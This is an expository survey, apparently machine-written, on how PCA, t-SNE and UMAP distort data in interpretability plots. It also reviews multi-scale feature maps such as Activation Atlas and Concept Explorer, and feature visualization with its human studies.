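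When n points are all the same distance apart, their variance is spread equally over n − 1 perpendicular directions. A two-dimensional PCA plot therefore keeps 2/(n − 1) of the variance, which is 67 per cent for four points but only 2 per cent for 101. The choice of two directions is also arbitrary, because all of them hold the same share. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, note that PCA then amounts to a random projection, and that the plot can show structure and outliers that do not exist.

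t-SNE can do even worse with such points. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, started from 200 equidistant points and changed the squared distances by 1 per cent or less. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew completely different pictures, and so did UMAP. They also proved that any picture t-SNE can produce from any data set of a given size can also come from points that are almost equidistant. They designed the changes to produce particular pictures, so random noise would rarely have such a dramatic effect.

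Nearly equidistant points are common in interpretability, because superposition depends on directions that are almost at right angles. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) describes SAE features from two models of gene activity in single cells. The average cosine between the features' decoder directions was 0.0007, where 0 means a right angle, and UMAP plots of the directions were shapeless clouds. A graph that linked features active in the same cells was more useful, and it used information that the directions did not contain.

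### How settings change the picture

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, ran t-SNE on artificial data whose true shape they knew. Two well-separated clusters were visible at perplexities from 5 to 50, although their shapes varied. At a perplexity of 2, small local variations dominated the plot, and at 100, which was too high for the number of points, the clusters merged. Stopping the program too early produced pinched shapes that vanished when it ran longer.

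In another test, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, but they looked about the same size in the projection. This happens because step 2 above gives every point the same effective number of neighbours, which expands dense regions and contracts sparse ones.

Distances between clusters were also unreliable. The three researchers placed three clusters of 50 points so that one pair was five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed this arrangement well, but lower values made the clusters look evenly spaced. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing well.

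They also drew 500 points at random from a single cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to contain distinct clusters. Someone adjusting the perplexity until a pattern appeared would have stopped there. UMAP can also produce false clusters when the number of neighbours k is low, which McInnes and colleagues compare to seeing constellations among the stars.

Wattenberg and colleagues recommend looking at plots made with several perplexity values. Readers of published plots often can't do this, and Jeon and colleagues found that almost none of the papers they examined reported their settings.

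Running the program again is a useful but insufficient check. On a knotted loop of points, five runs at perplexity 2 gave two circles and three different broken curves, while five runs at perplexity 50 agreed. Runs that agree can still be misleading. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the plots are extremely stable even though they fit noise.

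### What a viewer can read from each plot

| Reading | PCA | t-SNE and UMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Near neighbours | Weak: neighbours on the plot may be far apart in the data | The best use of these plots, although many exact neighbours change |
| Distance between clusters | At least as large in the data; a good guide if the plot keeps most of the variance | Unreliable |
| Cluster size | Shows the spread in two directions only | Unreliable: the methods even out sizes |
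| Density | A rough guide, since points can pile up from other dimensions | Unreliable, for the same reason as size |
| Empty space | A real gap, but perhaps a small one compared with distances in other dimensions | May come from the method |

Jeon and colleagues make a similar distinction. From earlier benchmarks and user studies, they conclude that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, and that PCA is better for comparing distances, densities and the separation between classes.

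Jeon and colleagues' view of outliers conflicts with the results of Bergam and colleagues, who proved that t-SNE cannot show a point as extremely isolated. For a large data set, the gap in the plot between one point and the rest can be at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however remote the point is in the data. In practice, the gap was rarely more than a fifth of the width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the other records, while PCA kept most of them apart. People may well find outliers more easily in t-SNE plots when the plots show them, as in the user study that Jeon and colleagues cite, but a t-SNE plot without outliers is poor evidence that the data have none.

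Gaps between clusters are unreliable because adding the same amount C to every squared distance in the data doesn't change a t-SNE plot. In step 1 of t-SNE, every exponential shrinks by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels out. For example, let the squared distances be 1 within clusters and 9 between them, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 99 gives 100 and 108, so the distances are 10 and about 10.4, a difference of only 4 per cent. t-SNE draws the same well-separated clusters in both cases. UMAP doesn't have this property exactly, but its picture hardly changed either when Bergam and colleagues weakened the clusters in a real data set in this way.

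### The dispute over plots of single cells

Researchers have argued most fiercely about these plots in genomics, where they measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. They commonly use PCA to reduce the data to a few dozen dimensions, then t-SNE or UMAP to reduce it to two. Chari and Pachter argue that the resulting plots distort the data so much that using them to explore it does more harm than good.

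They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the plot with its 30 nearest neighbours in the full data. The average Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common, was consistently above 0.7. At exactly 0.7, a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. They also ranked cell types by their distance from one another, and the rankings on the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with those in the full data. Among groups of equidistant or neighbouring cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest grew between 4-fold and 200-fold. The first reduction by PCA also lost many neighbours, particularly in larger data sets.

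Their most famous demonstration was Picasso, a program that arranges cells in any shape the user chooses, such as an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, or better.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but rejected the conclusion, because both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP are not meant to preserve. They instead tested whether a cell's ten nearest neighbours on the plot revealed its type. Accuracy was above 90 per cent for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62 per cent for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP kept only 15 to 40 per cent of a cell's exact neighbours, but PCA and the elephant kept less than 5 per cent.

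These findings are compatible because a cell on a t-SNE plot loses most of its exact neighbours, but the ones that replace them are usually of the same type. The elephant therefore shows only that the two distance measures don't distinguish a good plot from an absurd one.

A problem for the defence is that the cell types came from clustering the same data. Chari and Pachter point out that common software uses the same graph of neighbours for clustering and plotting, so some agreement between the clusters and the plot is built in. Lause and colleagues addressed this with simulated cells whose types they knew, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types. This is good evidence that the methods reveal real clusters, but it doesn't show that every cluster on a plot is real, and the results of Bergam and colleagues give reason to doubt that.

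The two sides also disagree about whether a projection should preserve the original distances. Lause and colleagues argue that distances in thousands of dimensions are poor guides to similarity. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores such additions. This property exaggerates weak clusters but can also recover real ones from noise, and the plot alone can't show which has happened. Both sides accept that nobody should measure distances on these plots. Lause and colleagues would still use the plots to form hypotheses, which researchers should then test in the full data. This position seems more reasonable, provided that researchers do run the tests.

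### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two scores measure how well neighbourhoods survive a projection. Trustworthiness falls when the plot brings in false neighbours:

T(k) = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σ (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum covers every point j that is among the k nearest neighbours of i on the plot but not in the data, and r(i, j) is the rank of j by distance from i in the data. With k = 10, a false neighbour that ranks 12th in the data adds 2 to the sum, and one that ranks 500th adds 490. Near misses add little to the sum, so the score penalises them less than a count of exact neighbours would.

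Continuity falls when the plot separates points that are neighbours in the data. Its formula is the same as for trustworthiness, except that the inner sum covers points that are among the k nearest in the data but not on the plot, and the ranks come from the plot. A plot that splits one cluster in two can score well on trustworthiness and badly on continuity, and the reverse can happen when a plot places two clusters on top of each other.

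A perfect plot scores 1 for both trustworthiness and continuity. In *Trustworthiness and metrics in visualizing similarity of gene expression*, Kaski, Nikkilä and colleagues used these scores to compare plots of yeast and mouse data, and estimated that random neighbours would score about 0.5 on each. A score of 0.86 is therefore less impressive than it would be if random neighbours scored 0.

Both scores leave out most of what viewers like to read from a plot. If the k nearest neighbours of every point belong to its own cluster, both in the data and on the plot, a whole cluster could move to the other side of the plot without changing either score. A single average can also hide a badly torn region. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package that deals with this by marking where a plot stretches, compresses or breaks up neighbourhoods.

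A plot can also score well by reproducing noise, because it is scored against the neighbours in the data, even if noise made them neighbours. *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise* argues for comparing the plot with the underlying signal instead. This is possible in simulations, where the signal is known, but the signal in a language model's activations is usually what the researcher is trying to find.

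### Projections of language models

Most measurements of distortion come from biology, but some recent ones concern language models. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics and represented each by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. They then added 220 artificial points, placed to be near neighbours of many articles. This halved the t-SNE plot's silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the topics are. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the topics as distinct as before, because t-SNE placed the outliers inside the existing clusters.

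A PCA plot can also show more of the information in some layers of a model than in others. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that variance in the residual stream is spread over more dimensions in early layers than in later ones. A plot of an early layer therefore probably leaves out more than a plot of a later one, and a difference between the two plots may not reflect a difference in how well organised the layers are.

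Researchers often respond to such doubts by trying another method. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows groups of words with related meanings in a small autoencoder's internal representations, and the groups appear with UMAP, t-SNE and PaCMAP. This rules out a quirk of one program as the cause, but it is weaker evidence against faults that the methods share, and t-SNE and UMAP share some. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) instead limits its claims from UMAP plots to large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other.

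The most thorough example is *The Shape of Addition*, by Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026). They gave the open model Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems with three long numbers to add, and recorded the 2,560 activations in its final layer as it produced one digit of each answer. A UMAP plot showed ten clusters, one for each digit. Each cluster split into three according to the amount carried from the column to the right, and wrong answers mostly lay in the sparse zones between groups. t-SNE gave a similar picture, but PCA showed only the ten digits. For k = 50, trustworthiness was 0.995 for UMAP, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.863 for PCA.

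The first two principal components held only 18 per cent of the variance. Wen and colleagues take PCA's failure as a sign that the model represents addition in a curved, non-linear way, but the low share doesn't establish this. With ten equidistant cluster centres, the first two components would hold only 2/9, or 22 per cent, of the variance between clusters, even without any curvature.

The UMAP plot suggested where to look, but their main finding doesn't depend on it, because they measured distances again in all 2,560 dimensions and found the same ordering of states. They also tested the finding by pushing the activations along a direction that encodes the carry. In four sample problems, correcting a wrong answer near the boundary between two digits took a smaller push than changing a right answer well inside a group.

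## Maps that show networks at several levels of detail

The plot of addition problems in *The Shape of Addition* had 10,000 points but only ten digits to label. A map of SAE features has a point for every feature, often tens of thousands or more, and each feature has its own description. A scatter plot of that size is hard to read even if the projection is good.

### Why a single scatter plot fails

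The most obvious problem is overlap. *PixelatedScatter* (Guo, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 559,509 points on a canvas of 800 by 800 pixels. The canvas has 640,000 pixels, enough for every point to have its own, but the points crowd into some regions and leave others nearly empty. The picture's density scale runs up to 20 points per pixel. Making the points transparent helps only where a few overlap, because the layers soon look solid.

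Labels run out of room much sooner. If a short label is 100 by 12 pixels, the same canvas holds about 530 labels with no gaps between them. For the map of 36,864 features described below, that is one label for every 69 features.

Drawing fewer points reduces the overlap but can remove rare features. If a tool draws a random tenth of the points, all five features in a related group will be missing about 59 per cent of the time. *Evaluation of Sampling Methods for Scatterplots* (2020) reports that random sampling was best for preserving the relative density of regions, while other methods were best for keeping outliers. Density maps, which shade each region by the number of points in it, also tend to lose outliers, since a few isolated points barely change the shade.

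Guo and colleagues respond by redistributing the shades. Their method divides the plot into regions of roughly even density and gives each region a new density, equal to the share of the total area that is no denser than that region. Three regions of equal size with 1, 2 and 20 points per pixel would get densities of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The sparsest region stays visible and the order is preserved, but the densest region looks only three times as dense as the sparsest, although it has 20 times as many points.

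Another response is to begin with an overview, as Shneiderman advises. A map with several levels of detail first shows a few summaries or representative points, then replaces them with more detailed ones as the viewer zooms in.

Some of the best evidence that maps with several levels of detail can recover rare items comes from biology. An earlier analysis of 5.2 million cells from blood and intestines had left out 78.8 per cent of them, partly because t-SNE could not handle so many. In *Visual analysis of mass cytometry data by hierarchical stochastic neighbour embedding*, van Unen, Höllt and colleagues (2017) analysed all of the cells with HSNE, a version of t-SNE with several levels of detail. They started from an overview of 4,090 representative cells and zoomed in on one group of immune cells, then on part of that group, until they reached 59,775 individual cells, or 1.2 per cent of the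 data. These cells formed 19 clusters, of which eight matched known cell types and eleven resembled known types but did not fully meet their definitions. The new analysis found rare populations that the old one had missed, but it also used nearly five times as many cells, so the levels of detail don't fully explain the improvement.

### Activation Atlas

An early map of this kind for neural networks is the Activation Atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. It shows the inside of InceptionV1, the image classifier that Summit also covers. The team built it in five steps:

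1. They ran one million images through the network and recorded the activations of a layer at one random place in each image. Each record is a list of several hundred numbers.
2. They used UMAP to project the million records onto a plane.
3. They laid a grid over the plane and averaged the records in each cell.
4. For each average, they synthesised an image that produces a similar pattern of activations.
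5. They labelled each cell with the class it supports most. The support that a record h gives to a class with score z is h · ∇z, which multiplies each activation by the rate at which z rises with it and adds up the results. The support from a cell is the average over its records.

The result is a mosaic of small pictures. In one middle layer, the pictures change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. The labels on the water cells include "starfish" and "sea lion" although those cells show no animals, which suggests that the network uses the sea as evidence for sea creatures.

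The team also made maps that compare two classes. These keep only the activations relevant to either class and arrange them from left to right by which class they favour. In the comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one picture resembled both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If the network used the same detector for both, a baseball should make a whale look more like a shark to it. The team pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer changed to great white shark. With a larger baseball, it changed to baseball.

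The team repeated the test with ten patches for each of several class comparisons, on 1,000 images per class. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two in five images, or one in two when the team chose the best corner and size for each image. They also tried patches of random noise, to check that the effect did not come just from covering part of the picture. Noodle patches were less effective at changing the answer from frying pan to wok. This fits the map, where the noodle pictures were closer to the middle and so favoured woks less strongly.

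This is better evidence than most maps provide, because Carter and colleagues used the map to make a prediction that could have failed. But it doesn't show how often such predictions succeed. They chose the examples, tested only one network, and say some comparisons yield no useful patches. They expect a different method would be better for finding useful patches systematically.

### What averaging hides

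The averages in the atlas, like those in ActiVis, can blur different groups together. Suppose half the records in a cell are near (10, 0) and the other half near (0, 10). Their average is (5, 5), and the image synthesised from it shows a blend of activations that may not occur for any photograph. If 99 records in a cell are responses to fur and one is a response to an eye, the image will show fur. UMAP makes such mixtures more likely because it can put quite different activations in the same cell.

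Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen grid can hide important features. They tried clustering the activations directly, which would have kept each average close to real activations, but found the resulting images harder to interpret. A grid also makes zooming simple. In some of their later examples, the grid becomes finer as the viewer zooms in, so a group hidden in a large cell can get a cell of its own. But the coarse map gives little help in deciding where to zoom, because the size of a cell can show how many activations it contains but not how varied they are.

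The atlases are also hard to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places on the maps of two layers, and the team says it is hard to learn anything from atlases of two slightly different models.

### Drawing millions of points

Computers can now draw very large scatter plots quickly. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple tool of the same name that runs in a web browser. In a test with synthetic data on a laptop, the tool drew 4 million points at 60 frames per second and more than 10 million at 25. The view measured 1600 by 1600 pixels, or 2.56 million in total, so even 4 million points outnumbered the pixels. The tool therefore also offers a density view with contour lines, and labels that stay in consistent places as the viewer zooms.

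Ren and colleagues note that the tool cannot show two data sets side by side, that its layout is fixed, and that they did not run a user study. Another problem is that the tool automatically labels clusters it finds on the plane, not in the original data. If the projection creates a false cluster, the tool will label it, which may make the cluster more convincing.

WizMap, an earlier tool by Wang, Hohman and Chau (2023), mainly contributes labels at several scales. It divides the plane into four squares, divides each of those into four, and so on. For every square, it joins all the texts inside and picks out words that are common there but rare in other squares. Viewers see words for large squares when zoomed out and words for smaller squares as they zoom in. Summarising 1.8 million texts at three levels took about 55 seconds on a laptop, and one example map has 3.6 million points. Wang and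 colleagues warn that the labels are sensitive to the size of the squares, and they too leave a user study to later work.

### HUMAP: choosing landmarks by random walks

Dividing a two-dimensional map into squares can split a cluster or combine two unrelated ones. HUMAP, a hierarchical version of UMAP by Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues (2021), instead builds its levels from the original data before drawing them.

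It starts from the same graph as UMAP, in which wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link from point i to its neighbour j. A random walker at point i moves to j with probability

Tᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / Σₘ wᵢₘ

where the sum covers the nearest neighbours of i. With three neighbours and weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. HUMAP starts ten walks of ten steps from every point and counts where they end. The points with the highest counts become landmarks, which represent the data at the next level up. The user decides how many landmarks there are.

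HUMAP then needs to know which landmarks are similar. It sends out more walks from the other points, and when a walk reaches a landmark, the starting point joins that landmark's neighbourhood. Let R be a table with a row for each point and a column for each landmark, containing a 1 where the point belongs to the landmark's neighbourhood and a 0 elsewhere. The entry of RᵀR for landmarks u and v is then the number of points they share, and their similarity is

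s(u, v) = (RᵀR)ᵤᵥ / M

where M is the size of the largest neighbourhood. The dissimilarity, 1 − s(u, v), takes the place of distance when UMAP lays out the landmarks.

For example, if the largest neighbourhood has 50 points and two landmarks share 10, their similarity is 0.2 and their dissimilarity is 0.8. Two landmarks with identical neighbourhoods of five points get a similarity of only 0.1. The formula therefore makes small neighbourhoods appear far from all others. UMAP adjusts for the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, which should offset part of this effect.

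To zoom in, a user selects some landmarks, and HUMAP projects the points they represent. It starts the landmarks at their old positions and lets them move only slightly, so that a cluster on the left of the overview stays on the left. But Marcílio-Jr and colleagues found that distances on the full map matched distances in the data better when the landmarks could move freely. They had not yet tested whether a stable layout helps people.

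### Concept Explorer: from a coarse cluster to "@Override"

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) applied HUMAP to SAE features from SmolLM2, a small open language model. Their tool, Concept Explorer, covers 36,864 features from one layer. They processed 1.7 million sentences and collected the 16 passages that activated each feature most. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini wrote a short explanation of each feature from those passages. Another model turned each explanation into a vector, and HUMAP arranged the vectors in levels.

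The overview shows landmarks as circles, with larger circles for those that represent more features. In one example, Marcílio-Jr and Eler select a landmark in a cluster about markers and symbols. It represents 20 features, which separate into smaller groups when the tool projects them on the level below. Programming terms and symbols are on the left, list separators are at the bottom right, and placeholder markers and code annotations are at the top right. The top-right group includes feature 11770, which, according to its explanation, responds to "@Override", an annotation that Java programmers put before certain methods. A user would be unlikely to search for this feature without already suspecting it existed.

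Concept Explorer places each feature by the content of its explanation, not by when the feature is active or its direction in the model. A wrong explanation therefore puts the feature in the wrong place, and the paper's appendix appears to contain many such cases. The prompt for GPT-5 mini marked the activating word in each passage with double angle brackets, and 18 of the 21 features listed under "Markers" in the appendix have explanations that mention angle brackets. One or two of these features may respond to brackets in the original text, but most of the explanations probably describe the brackets that the prompt added.

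The explanation of feature 19336, for example, describes a placeholder used to hide the full stops in web addresses, and gives addresses in which the full stop is inside double angle brackets. The feature more likely responds to ordinary full stops in web addresses. An error in one prompt seems to have created much of a cluster, which looks no different on the map from a real one. "@Override" may be near these features only because its explanation also mentions annotations and marking.

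Concept Explorer offers three signs of a rare concept: a position far from any dense group, a small region of influence, and an explanation unlike the others. All three depend on the explanations, so they identify unusual descriptions rather than features that are seldom active. A feature that is active on half of all sentences could count as rare if its description were unusual enough.

This one case study is the only evidence for the tool. Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not compare it with an ordinary UMAP plot or a search box, and nobody outside the project tried to find anything with it.

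Other maps of SAE features use labels in similar ways. *ConceptViz* (2025) groups features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters and names each cluster with five keywords from its features' explanations. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) maps 131,072 features of a Gemma model and pushes topics apart in the layout by multiplying the strength of links between features with different topic labels by about 0.028. The paper rightly warns that the gaps between topics are not an independent test of whether the topics are coherent.

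A map can avoid this dependence on labels by grouping features that are active on the same inputs. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) does so, but it first discards rare features, which it defines as those active on fewer than 3 per cent of its sample sentences for Gemma models and 1 per cent for a Llama model.

### Starting from a curated list of concepts

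Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, argue against mapping every feature at once. Their reasons include distortion, overlap and the many SAE features that are polysemantic or of poor quality. Their tool, SAE Semantic Explorer, shows only features related to a user-supplied list of concepts.

Yan and colleagues applied the tool to Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers with about 65,000 SAE features each. They tried two lists, one of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories, such as food and mammals, and one of 1,683 academic topics from eight disciplines. For each concept, the tool retrieves features whose AI-written explanations are close to it in meaning, with a cosine similarity above 0.5 by default.

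The explanations determine which features appear, but the features' own directions determine where they go. The tool shows them in a UMAP plot and beside it in a graph made by a method called ball mapper, which comes from topology, the study of how shapes connect. Ball mapper works in the original high-dimensional space:

1. It chooses some points as centres, so that balls of a given radius around them cover all the points.
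2. It draws each ball as a node.
3. It links two nodes if their balls have at least one point in common.

Suppose five points lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10. Balls of radius 1.5 centred on 1, 3 and 10 contain {0, 1, 2}, {2, 3} and {10}. The first two balls share the point at 2, so the graph links them but not the third. A link therefore always reflects real overlap in the data, which closeness on a UMAP plot does not guarantee. A missing link is less informative. With centres at 0, 3 and 10, the balls contain {0, 1}, {2, 3} and {10}, so the graph has no links, even though 1 and 2 are as close together as any two of the points.

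By default, the tool shrinks the radius by a tenth at a time until no node has more than five features. This keeps the graph readable but also affects how finely the tool divides the data.

In one example, three features about music albums share a node in the graph. Two of them are nearest neighbours in the original space, but the UMAP plot distorts their closeness. Another node contains features for sugar, honey and bees, and connects the food features to the animal features. Across the set of everyday concepts, the UMAP plot shows two large clusters in the middle layers, while the graph shows many small ones. The paper does not establish which view is more accurate, since the number of clusters depends on the radius as well as on the data.

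Yan and colleagues chose these examples themselves and did not report a user study. They acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the automatic explanations, as Concept Explorer's do. A wrong explanation moves a feature to the wrong place in Concept Explorer, while in SAE Semantic Explorer it can make a relevant feature disappear or bring in an irrelevant one.

### What each approach can find

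A curated list of concepts can miss features such as "@Override", which would not appear in a search based on everyday concepts and would be unlikely to be on a list of academic topics. Someone looking for unexpected behaviour in a model may not know which concepts to list.

SAE Semantic Explorer, by contrast, can show relationships between features that a viewer could not learn from their explanations. When Yan and colleagues looked up "fox", they repeatedly found features that the explanations connected with Fox News, and the nearest neighbour was a feature for wolves. A map of explanations would probably have put the Fox News features among those for media, but the features' directions suggest that the model also relates them to animals.

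A ranked table of features is sometimes a better starting point than a map. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that lists features in a table and ranks them by their relation to a classifier's predictions and errors. For a model that sorts news articles, a user can find the features most associated with science stories that the model mistakes for business stories. This requires articles with known topics, but it takes the user directly to features that may help explain a particular error. In a pilot study, five doctoral students generally found the rankings helpful. Several also wanted to see groups of related features, which the table did not provide.

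| Tool | What it can reveal | What it needs in advance | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Atlas | Common patterns of activation that nobody has named | A representative sample of inputs | Rare patterns averaged into a larger group |
| Concept Explorer | Unexpected groups of features and unusual descriptions | An accurate explanation of every feature | Relations that the explanations leave out |
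| SAE Semantic Explorer | Relations among features for chosen concepts | A list of concepts and accurate explanations | Concepts that are not on the list |
| SAEfarer | Features associated with particular predictions or errors | Inputs with known correct labels | Relations between features |

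## Showing what a neuron or feature responds to

A map or ranked table can lead a viewer to one neuron or feature among thousands, but the viewer still has to find out what it responds to. Tools for image models usually show the photographs that activate the unit most strongly, sometimes with synthetic images beside them. Tools for language models show passages of text with the unit's activations marked in colour.

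### Making an image from noise

The small pictures in the Activation Atlas came from feature visualisation, a method that starts with an image of random noise and changes it step by step until it strongly activates a chosen part of the network. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the version that later studies tested and applies it to InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet.

If a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit on image x, each step is

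x ← x + η∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) lists how fast the activation would rise with each pixel, and η sets the size of the step. For example, a neuron with weights of 3 and −4 and no bias has an activation of 2 when its inputs are 2 and 1. Its gradient there is (3, −4), so a step with η = 0.1 changes the inputs to 2.3 and 0.6 and raises the activation to 4.5. In a deep network the gradient depends on the image, so the program has to recompute it at every step.

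The target can be a neuron at one place in the image, the average over a whole channel, or the score for a class. For classes, *Feature Visualization* recommends the raw score over the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

The main argument for synthetic images is that they can separate what activates a unit from what only appears alongside it. InceptionV1's training photographs of tench usually show fingers as well as the fish. The photographs that most activate a finger channel might therefore all contain a fish, while a synthetic image made from noise should contain one only if the fish itself raises the activation.

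Without further constraints, though, the result is an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit strongly and occur in no photograph. They seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. To get something recognisable, a program can instead maximise

E[a(τ(x))] − λR(x)

where τ is a small random change to the image, E is the average over such changes, R(x) is a penalty for fine noise, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Researchers have combined several kinds of constraint:

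- The penalty R(x) can add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both suppress noise, but they also discourage real edges.
- The random change τ shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. This removes patterns that activate the unit only when every pixel is in exactly the right place.
- The program can adjust the strength of coarse and fine waves that add up to the image, instead of adjusting the pixels directly. If it scales the waves suitably, fine patterns no longer dominate the early steps. This rules out no image, but it changes which ones the program is likely to reach.
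- A second model, trained on real photographs, can keep the image realistic. This gives the most lifelike results, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the network and which from the second model.

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several constraints because earlier images were hard to recognise. A constraint that makes an image look more natural also makes it a less direct record of what the unit responds to most strongly.

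A single image may also show only one of the things a unit responds to. The remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to make several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image, the program computes a table G whose entry Gᵢⱼ multiplies the activations of channels i and j at each position and adds up the products. The table records which patterns occur together, wherever they are. The program then adds this term to the objective:

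−Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b)

The sum covers all pairs of images a and b. The cosine is 1 when two tables are the same apart from scale, so similar images lower the total.

For one unit, a single synthetic image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. A varied set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and included one of a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. But requiring the synthetic images to differ can also introduce irrelevant details, so a viewer still needs to check the photographs.

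### Tests with people

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these images help people predict what a channel in InceptionV1 will respond to. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated the channel and nine that had the opposite effect. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, would activate the channel more. The reference images were either all synthetic or all photographs.

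The ten people in the main experiment chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When they answered correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster and more confident with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72 per cent with synthetic images and 91 per cent with photographs. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to about 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for photographs.

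Photographs may have had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply, fairly, that the purpose is to explain how networks respond to natural images. However, their test does not measure the supposed strength of synthetic images, which is separating the cause of a response from things that merely appear alongside it. If fish and fingers always appear together, a participant can match two photographs of anglers without knowing whether the fish or the fingers activate the channel. The experiment shows that photographs are better for predicting responses to similar photographs, but not that they are better for finding the cause.

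In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, the same team later tested whether larger and newer networks were easier to interpret (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). They compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 76,000 of these passed the quality checks.

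People were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model when they had photographs as references. Neither model size nor the amount of training data made a practical difference, and the newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for every model the team tested them on.

The scores also depended heavily on using extreme test images. The team repeated the experiment on two models with test images from the 99th percentile of activation. In a collection of a million images, 10,000 would still have higher activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. The units' activations had no separate peak at the top of the range that might have explained the drop. People had learned to recognise the most extreme cases, but little about how the unit responded to other images.

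### Images that show something else

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its synthetic images depict almost anything. They altered InceptionV1 so that the images showed patterns they chose, such as the *Mona Lisa*, while its accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. The alteration works because noise and synthetic images are easy to distinguish from photographs, so a network can process them differently. A dishonest developer could therefore mislead an auditor who relied on such images.

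They also found a problem in the unaltered network. If a synthetic image for the class "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is that between photographs of the same class. The synthetic images scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. The test covered one method and the units of the final layer, but its result is more worrying than the deliberate trick because nobody had tampered with the network.

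Part of the difficulty is that a unit's highest and lowest activations don't determine the ones in between. For example, two units may both reach their maximum of 10 on one image and their minimum of 0 on another, yet on ordinary photographs of cats one has an activation of 9 and the other an activation of 1. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing only the maximum and minimum and where they occur can't guarantee a better prediction than the midpoint, which is 5 here. This is a worst-case result, and participants in the earlier experiments did predict many responses correctly. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to suggest hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real examples too.

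These studies examined image classifiers that are small by today's standards. Much interpretability research has since moved to language models, where the studies' warnings about extreme inputs still apply.

### Colouring text by activation

Pixels can change by tiny amounts, but there is nothing halfway between two words, so a program can't improve a text by following a gradient in the same simple way. Tools for language models usually show existing passages instead and shade each token according to the unit's activation there. A made-up football neuron might give these values:

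| | The | goalkeeper | injured | his | knee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Shade, if the neuron's maximum of 9.1 is darkest | 0% | 87% | 9% | 3% | 34% |
| Shade, if the passage's maximum is darkest | 0% | 100% | 10% | 4% | 39% |

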